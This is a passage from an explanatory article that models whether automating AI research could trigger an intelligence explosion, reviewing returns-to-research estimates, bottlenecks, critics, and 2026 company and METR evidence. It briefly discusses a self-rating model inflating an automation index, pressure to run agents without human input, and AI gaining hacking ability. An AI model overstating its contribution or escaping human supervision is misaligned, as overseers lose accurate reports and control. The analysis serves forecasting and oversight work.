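Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with a toy model in which progress consists of papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before,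 the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

The substitution L = CA assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research AI can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lets the strength of this link vary. In Jones's notation, if a 1% rise in efficiency raises AI's research ability by s%, the exponent becomes 1 − β + λs. In the table's accelerating example, lowering s from 1 to 0.8 reduces the exponent from 1.1 to 0.98, and progress fades. Cunningham and colleagues also calibrated their model with data up to 2026 and tentatively found that the loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration.

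### Estimates of r

Forethought estimates r from analyses by Epoch AI that compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers in the field grew. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Forethought also mentions a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch that puts r for language models at least as high as for image recognition.

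Most of these figures are above 1, but none measures quite the right thing. The image recognition estimate concerns the efficiency of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a fixed set of chips can support depends on the efficiency of running one. Counting researchers is also a crude measure of effort. If researchers became more skilled on average, or got much more computing power for experiments, effort grew faster than the headcount and the true r is lower.

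Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Forethought supposes that full automation has cut the doubling time for efficiency to one month. With r = 0.7 and no duplicated effort, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With r = 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, find that the outcome depends on the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of efficiency as well as on r. They estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year.

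A single r also leaves out which research tasks AI can and can't do. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes efficiency, how much work the same chips can do on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of tasks AI can perform at all.

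Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. A surplus in one doesn't make up for a shortfall in the other. If only efficiency improves, a growing AI workforce is eventually held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and those for efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. This figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model also leaves out the computing power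 needed for training and experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

### Several loops, and the limits of parallel work

These calculations cover only software and hold hardware fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

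Two loops can accelerate together even if each would fade alone. Suppose software research has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, as in the fading example, and chip research has the same values. Let H be the chips' efficiency. Better chips can also run more AI researchers, so the workforce is now proportional to A × H. If A and H grow at the same rate, the workforce grows as A², and the exponent becomes 1 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.75 = 1.45, because the second loop adds another λ but not another β.

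In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought puts the odds that a single feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These judgements rest on qualitative arguments. The loops that look strongest also take the longest to complete, since improving software can take weeks while producing more chips may require a new factory.

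All these models rely on λ staying constant however large the workforce becomes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it won't. If λ stays at 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by 100,000 makes progress 1,000 times as fast, however many there were to begin with. But no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to build and test some improvements before they can start on others. In AI research too, parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

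Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort anyone can usefully apply at one time. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but still faster than technology in general, a slower explosion occurs. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. With this ceiling, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion from software alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

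Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause one large rise in the ceiling, because copies of an AI can share what they know easily. But he stresses that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling would rise after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and observing when additional agents start to duplicate work.

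### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. Consider instead

dA/dt = A log(A)

The growth rate is now log(A). This rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it rises too slowly for A to reach infinity in a finite time. Log(A) grows exponentially, so A is squared at regular intervals, going for instance from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Ord thinks such growth could occur if exposure to one another's work made each AI researcher slightly more productive as their total number grew. He admits that even a little duplicated effort could prevent it.

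A more important reason to expect growth without a singularity is that improvement comes in rounds. An AI system can't contribute to its successor's successor until someone has built the successor, but equations of the form dA/dt = kAᵖ treat the feedback as instantaneous. Suppose A starts at 1, k = 1, p = 2 and time is in years. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose that each round takes a year and adds A² to A. After one year A is only 2. It then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is always finite.

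The same holds for any rule that adds a finite amount in each round, so long as the rounds don't get shorter. A can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite total.

Ord turns this into a theorem about the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. A mathematical singularity occurs if and only if, over infinitely many rounds, the generation times add up to a finite total and the sum of the improvements grows without limit.

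Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, the generation time shrinks towards zero, but the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, infinitely many rounds take about 1.64 years in total.

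The size of the improvements hardly matters to the theorem. Ord compares two extreme loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, which produces no singularity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds just 1/n to A, which does produce one. But if both start with A at 1, A passes 2,000 in the third round of the first loop, before two years are up. In the second loop, A gains only about 10 in nine and a half years and takes about a century to reach infinity. Whether growth has a mathematical singularity is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it would be in the years that people care about.

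### A floor on the generation time

Ord describes an early model of this kind, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985. At the time, computing speed doubled about every two years. Suppose that AI takes over the research behind these doublings. Each time computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The total approaches 48 months, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

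Since the doubling time halves with each doubling, this is the case p = 2. In Jones's equation it requires λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find. The history of chips contradicts this, because chipmakers needed ever more researchers to sustain the doublings.

Yudkowsky makes the same calculation with 18-month doublings and gets infinity after 36 months. He doesn't trust the number, but he still expects acceleration, because researchers who benefited from faster computers should improve computers faster than people have. He once put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the researchers' ability to improve them. In Jones's equation, this requires λ and β to be exactly equal, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should be.

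Solomonoff's model also fails if there is a minimum time for each round. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to make and test the new chips. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months and make computers 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it. Growth becomes exponential, though very fast, and nothing special happens at 48 months. A year after the fifth doubling, computers are about 131,000 times as fast as at the start.

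Ord considers it very likely that there is a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. An AI agent can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, but it probably can't get far this way without a better underlying model. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. AI could probably shorten these times a great deal, but not to zero.

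He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through phases. While people do the research, progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, if each round still brings the same percentage gain. Finally, A approaches some upper limit and levels off. Only the period of shrinking rounds would resemble the run-up to a mathematical singularity.

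This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would still never reach infinity. Nor does slow progress over some period rule out a singularity, because faster progress later could make up for it. Estimates of r have the same weakness because they describe past returns, and future returns may differ. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because what happens next depends so much on how far these times can fall.

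People could still be in danger even if progress did not keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed at ten, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

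## Limits that could stop an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires returns to research that are high and that last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that defenders of the hypothesis have given little reason to expect either. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that self-improving machines would then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpassed people by orders of magnitude.

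### The growth assumption

Thorstad thinks the growth an intelligence explosion requires is so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible, because rapid growth often stops. In 1960 a model of world population predicted that accelerating growth would make the population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

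Thorstad's best evidence that AI progress would slow is that ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, halving roughly every ten years. The doublings continued only because companies put far more labour and capital into research. The productivity of drug research fell even more steeply. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

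Ideas are getting harder to find, but an intelligence explosion could still happen if they don't get harder to find too quickly. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. In the models of self-improvement, an explosion requires only more than one. Those returns may not last. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

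Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. How much this proves depends on the scale used to measure performance, as the chess ratings example showed. Thorstad invited defenders of the intelligence explosion argument to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, though flawed, is now such a measure.

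Thorstad then asks whether Chalmers or Bostrom gives a reason to expect sustained acceleration. Chalmers relies on the example of Turing and his computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

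Bostrom reaches infinite growth by assuming that a system gets easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence. He supports this by supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, as Bloom's figures show. But correcting this mistake doesn't stop the explosion in Bostrom's model, because capacity grew much faster than effort, so Thorstad's objection also depends on the claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware capacity.

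So Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom leave a gap in their arguments. He concludes that people should put very little credence in the hypothesis. That seems reasonable if the hypothesis means growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. It is less reasonable for the weaker claim that progress would accelerate for a while, because estimates of the returns to AI software research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

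### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a different argument against the idea in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". According to a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most human intelligence is stored in civilization, and the environment currently limits it. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, he argues. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems using things like technology.

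Chollet supports his view with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that real-world problems are a small, orderly subset of these. He gives the example of a simple rule for predicting coin flips, which estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is about two thirds. The rule does well with any biased coin and loses little with a fair one. It fails to beat chance only when averaged over all possible sequences, most of which have no pattern. People are far more general than this rule, and a machine could be more general than people.

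Yudkowsky answers the point about civilization with the example of Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero began with none and reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without the knowledge civilization has accumulated. But most of the world can't be simulated like Go, where the rules are exact and a computer can play out a game and determine the winner almost instantly.

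Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how fast research goes when ideas need real tests. A researcher picks the best available idea with probability b and otherwise picks at random, and a share q of all ideas would work. The chance that a test succeeds is b + (1 − b)q. If b is 0.1 for a person and 0.9 for an AI, and one idea in ten works, the AI succeeds in 91% of its tests and the person in 19%, so the AI is nearly five times as fast. The AI is never more than nine times as fast, however rare good ideas become, because choosing better tests doesn't make each test shorter.

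The figure of nine follows from the assumed values of b. If people found the best idea only once in a thousand attempts, the limit would be 900. The fixed length of the tests matters more. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answer in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that a more intelligent experimenter may find a quicker experiment. For instance, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, a machine might learn the same thing from a set of tiny experiments. They admit that nobody can know in advance how often this would work.

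Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital work. In his simulations, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were fast. Research on AI software is mostly digital, so slow physical tests would limit a superintelligence's work in chemistry or manufacturing more than they would limit the improvement of AI itself.

Chollet also argues that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries, but science hasn't exploded. He expects intelligence to keep rising at the same linear pace as science, according to Mind Matters (2018). It isn't clear how anyone could show that scientific progress is linear. But science, like chipmaking, shows that a feedback loop can run for a long time without exploding. The loop in AI could be stronger, because a more efficient algorithm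 supplies more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics doesn't supply more physicists.

### One system or a whole economy

If progress did accelerate, one system might pull far ahead of the rest, or the gains might spread across the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single system could improve itself until it outgrew everyone else. He put the time from a critical point to superintelligence at "weeks or less", in a line from that year quoted by Luuk. He cited human evolution as one precedent, since fairly modest changes to an ape's brain allowed one species to leave the others far behind.

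Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms sell to one another and copy. Farming and industry both sped up economic growth enormously, but no single farm or factory took over the world. A project that tried to develop everything itself, instead of trading with its competitors, would have to innovate faster than all of them combined.

How far the leader pulls ahead depends largely on how quickly rivals can copy it. Suppose a company is six months ahead and AI systems double in ability every year. Its system is about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to a month and the company stays six months ahead, its system becomes 64 times as good. So acceleration can turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one, but only if the rival can't shorten the gap by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its models or working out its methods.

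Loosemore and Goertzel defend the idea of an explosion but are closer to Hanson on this point. They think it unlikely that a lone inventor could outpace large teams, or that a large team could keep such a long and difficult project secret. Their case for an explosion doesn't require a single winner. If Hanson is right, machines as a group could still far surpass people, though no single machine could dictate to the others.

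### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company automates its research but has no more chips than before, its millions of automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. In its main analysis of such an explosion, Forethought concluded that fixed computing power would slow progress but that plausible workarounds exist.

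Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing power. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing power to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research no matter how much thinking is added. For example, if the elasticity is one half and a company starts with the two inputs in balance, unlimited thinking would only double its research effort.

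With an elasticity below 1, a software explosion could occur only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so thinking and chips looked like good substitutes. Testing an idea for a bigger model may take a bigger experiment, so they also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. With that measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

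The results conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment kept getting more expensive.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. The second model therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, although that number is one of the things they needed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of the computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In the first model, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another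 way.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this only raises the limit. To escape it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

### Gains that depend on scale

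Some improvements barely show up in small tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed parts of small models one at a time and measured how much more computation each version needed to perform equally well. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

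Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the missing gain to two changes that help more at larger scales. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which process many pieces at once. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. They extrapolated that it was about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. The second was a better way to divide a training budget between the size of the model and the amount of text, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain in 2023. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

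This matters for any forecast that holds the number of chips fixed. Training budgets grew about fourfold a year, so measured efficiency would have kept rising for years after the invention of the Transformer even without another good idea. People who estimate the returns to research from that history may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of computing power could also prevent discoveries, because researchers might discard an idea that looks mediocre in a small test.

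The study extrapolates a long way from its largest models, which had only 29 million parameters, and small errors in how LSTMs scale would change the totals a good deal. It also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the later gains from training models to reason. A fixed compute budget can also be large, so a company that already has enormous data centres could discover and use a design that works only at that scale. If large gains require large compute budgets, the companies with the most chips benefit most, which makes it harder for gains to spread as widely as Hanson expected.

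Good training data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite work by Epoch AI's Anson Ho and colleagues suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Thorstad observes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow a process down. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that shows by how much. Suppose that building an AI system takes two steps and that the computation for each step adds to the total. Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiency of the two steps and A the efficiency of the whole:

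1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each fraction is an amount of computation, so higher efficiency means a smaller fraction. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, then 1/A = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so A is 1. Now suppose AI can improve only the second step.

| A₂ | A | Gain in A since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 2 | |

Overall efficiency, A, can at most double however efficient the second step becomes, because the first step still takes as much computation as before. A would level off even if A₂ doubled faster and faster. An observer would see rapid growth at first, then a slowdown.

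A spurt can be much larger if one of the two steps takes most of the computation and AI can improve that step. If the step takes 90% of the computation at the start, eliminating that computation makes the whole process ten times as efficient. If it takes 99%, the gain is a hundredfold. If AI later becomes able to improve the other step too, growth can start again.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A program can test in minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new network design is better may take a large training run. Some of the easily checked work also has little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, further improvements can at most double its speed. The switch to Transformers alone made up 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.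 If future progress also depends on finding new designs, a burst of progress from faster code could end well before it became an intelligence explosion.

Acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, so it could speed up while the ability to run a business or settle a dispute hardly improved. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues call it a narrow acceleration, whereas a broad one would also raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration could plausibly extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and might later spread to other work. It could still be dangerous, because AI could also improve quickly at breaking into computer systems, where success is easy to check too.

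### Ceilings

Growth has to stop eventually, but shrinking gains on a test can reflect the test's maximum score rather than a limit of the technology. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development grew to a projected 250 billion dollars. He takes this as evidence of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks, while progress continued on harder tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4.

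The physical limits Thorstad describes are real, but they are far above human-level intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts.

A limit on machine intelligence would make little practical difference to Good's argument if it were far above the human level. Loosemore and Goertzel read Good as describing how an explosion starts, without suggesting that it would continue forever. They have in mind machines 100 to 1,000 times as capable as people, and would count even a century-long climb to that level as an explosion of sorts. If the whole factor of 1,000 came from speed, they say, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. This may be optimistic, since a day at that speed equals less than three years of human thought, but people would still find it very hard to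 follow a world with many such machines.

Thorstad suggests that rejecting the singularity hypothesis removes the original reason to fear that superintelligent machines would threaten humanity. Rejecting it removes the reason to expect such machines to arrive suddenly. If AI doubled in intelligence every five years instead of every two months, governments would have far longer to prepare. But people would still end up living with machines much more capable than themselves, and they would need those machines to be as docile as Good hoped.

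## How much AI was speeding up AI research by 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using AI for so much of their own research that people could start to measure the feedback loop as well as model it. Most published figures measure something easy to count, such as how much code AI writes, rather than how much AI speeds up research. They also come mainly from the companies, which benefit commercially from seeming ahead.

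### What the companies report

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits in January 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) put the share above 90% by November 2026. The share measures who wrote the lines, so if a researcher works out a change in detail and Claude types it, the code counts as Claude's.

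Favaro and Clark also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't mean research went eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what the figure implies for researchers' productivity, and the discussion of his post contains a useful calculation. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and would produce twice as many results, using twice as much code. So if code output rose eightfold, either AI sped up the other work too or people now write more code for each result. The second probably explains a good part of the increase, because when code takes less effort to write, more ideas are worth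 testing. One commenter reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the work AI does on its own. Its six levels run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "AI collaborates", AI agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", people supervise only at a high level. In August 2026, Anthropic put more than 90% of its AI research and development at "AI collaborates" or above. The share that Claude led had risen from under 1% in February to 26%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the index.

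Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that Anthropic is handing important decisions to AI. But they also report that people at the leading companies still set the broad research directions and decide whether to release a model, so AI could lead a quarter of the projects without having chosen any of them.

People are now often the slowest part of the process. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If Claude never had to wait, a session would finish five times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to let it work without human input. But Claude might then do worse work, since that input includes corrections.

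OpenAI publishes different measures, so nobody can compare the two companies directly. In November 2026 its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. In July it had said that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to divert scarce chips to agents unless it expected them to be useful. But both figures measure how much AI OpenAI uses, and a day of an agent's work may be worth far less than a day of a researcher's.

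OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expected "AI research interns" by September 2026 and was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and did the measuring, so this is a company's assessment of its own product, like Anthropic's index.

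### Evidence from outside the companies

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced software developers faster. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates. In METR's survey of technical workers in May 2026, respondents thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the company describes the new model's abilities and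 risks.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as part of its case about the risks from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the case and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Much of the other evidence consisted of internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR but had not published it.

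The pace of progress would be better evidence than anyone's impression of it. Anthropic reported in a system card that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's independent assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, came closer to finding one. As Pistillo and colleagues summarise it, AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. AI may not have caused the whole doubling, since Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, and the estimate leaves out tasks that are hard to specify. Anthropic had said in a filing with the US financial regulator on 2 November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

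In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can do research without help. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

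Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that they had publicly doubted recursive self-improvement was imminent. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), they wrote of such tests, "We do not think there is an 'unbiased' way to conduct them." Still, this is the result one would expect if AI were good at engineering and poor at research judgement.

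In other tests, recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but the models fail many complex debugging tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat laxer than at the main conference. Models' judgement also seems to be improving. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, in a test Anthropic ran on its own models. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

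AI can already improve parts of itself. In July 2026 the company Weco claimed to have the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement, after its agent spent eight unattended days rebuilding the software that organises its own research. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could produce a better underlying model.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further instructions, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user has. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, but that there is little direct evidence that it could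 design a significantly better successor alone. He also thinks a few important improvements to the algorithms might be enough if the AI had a large company's chips.

### A calculation of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the loop was strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

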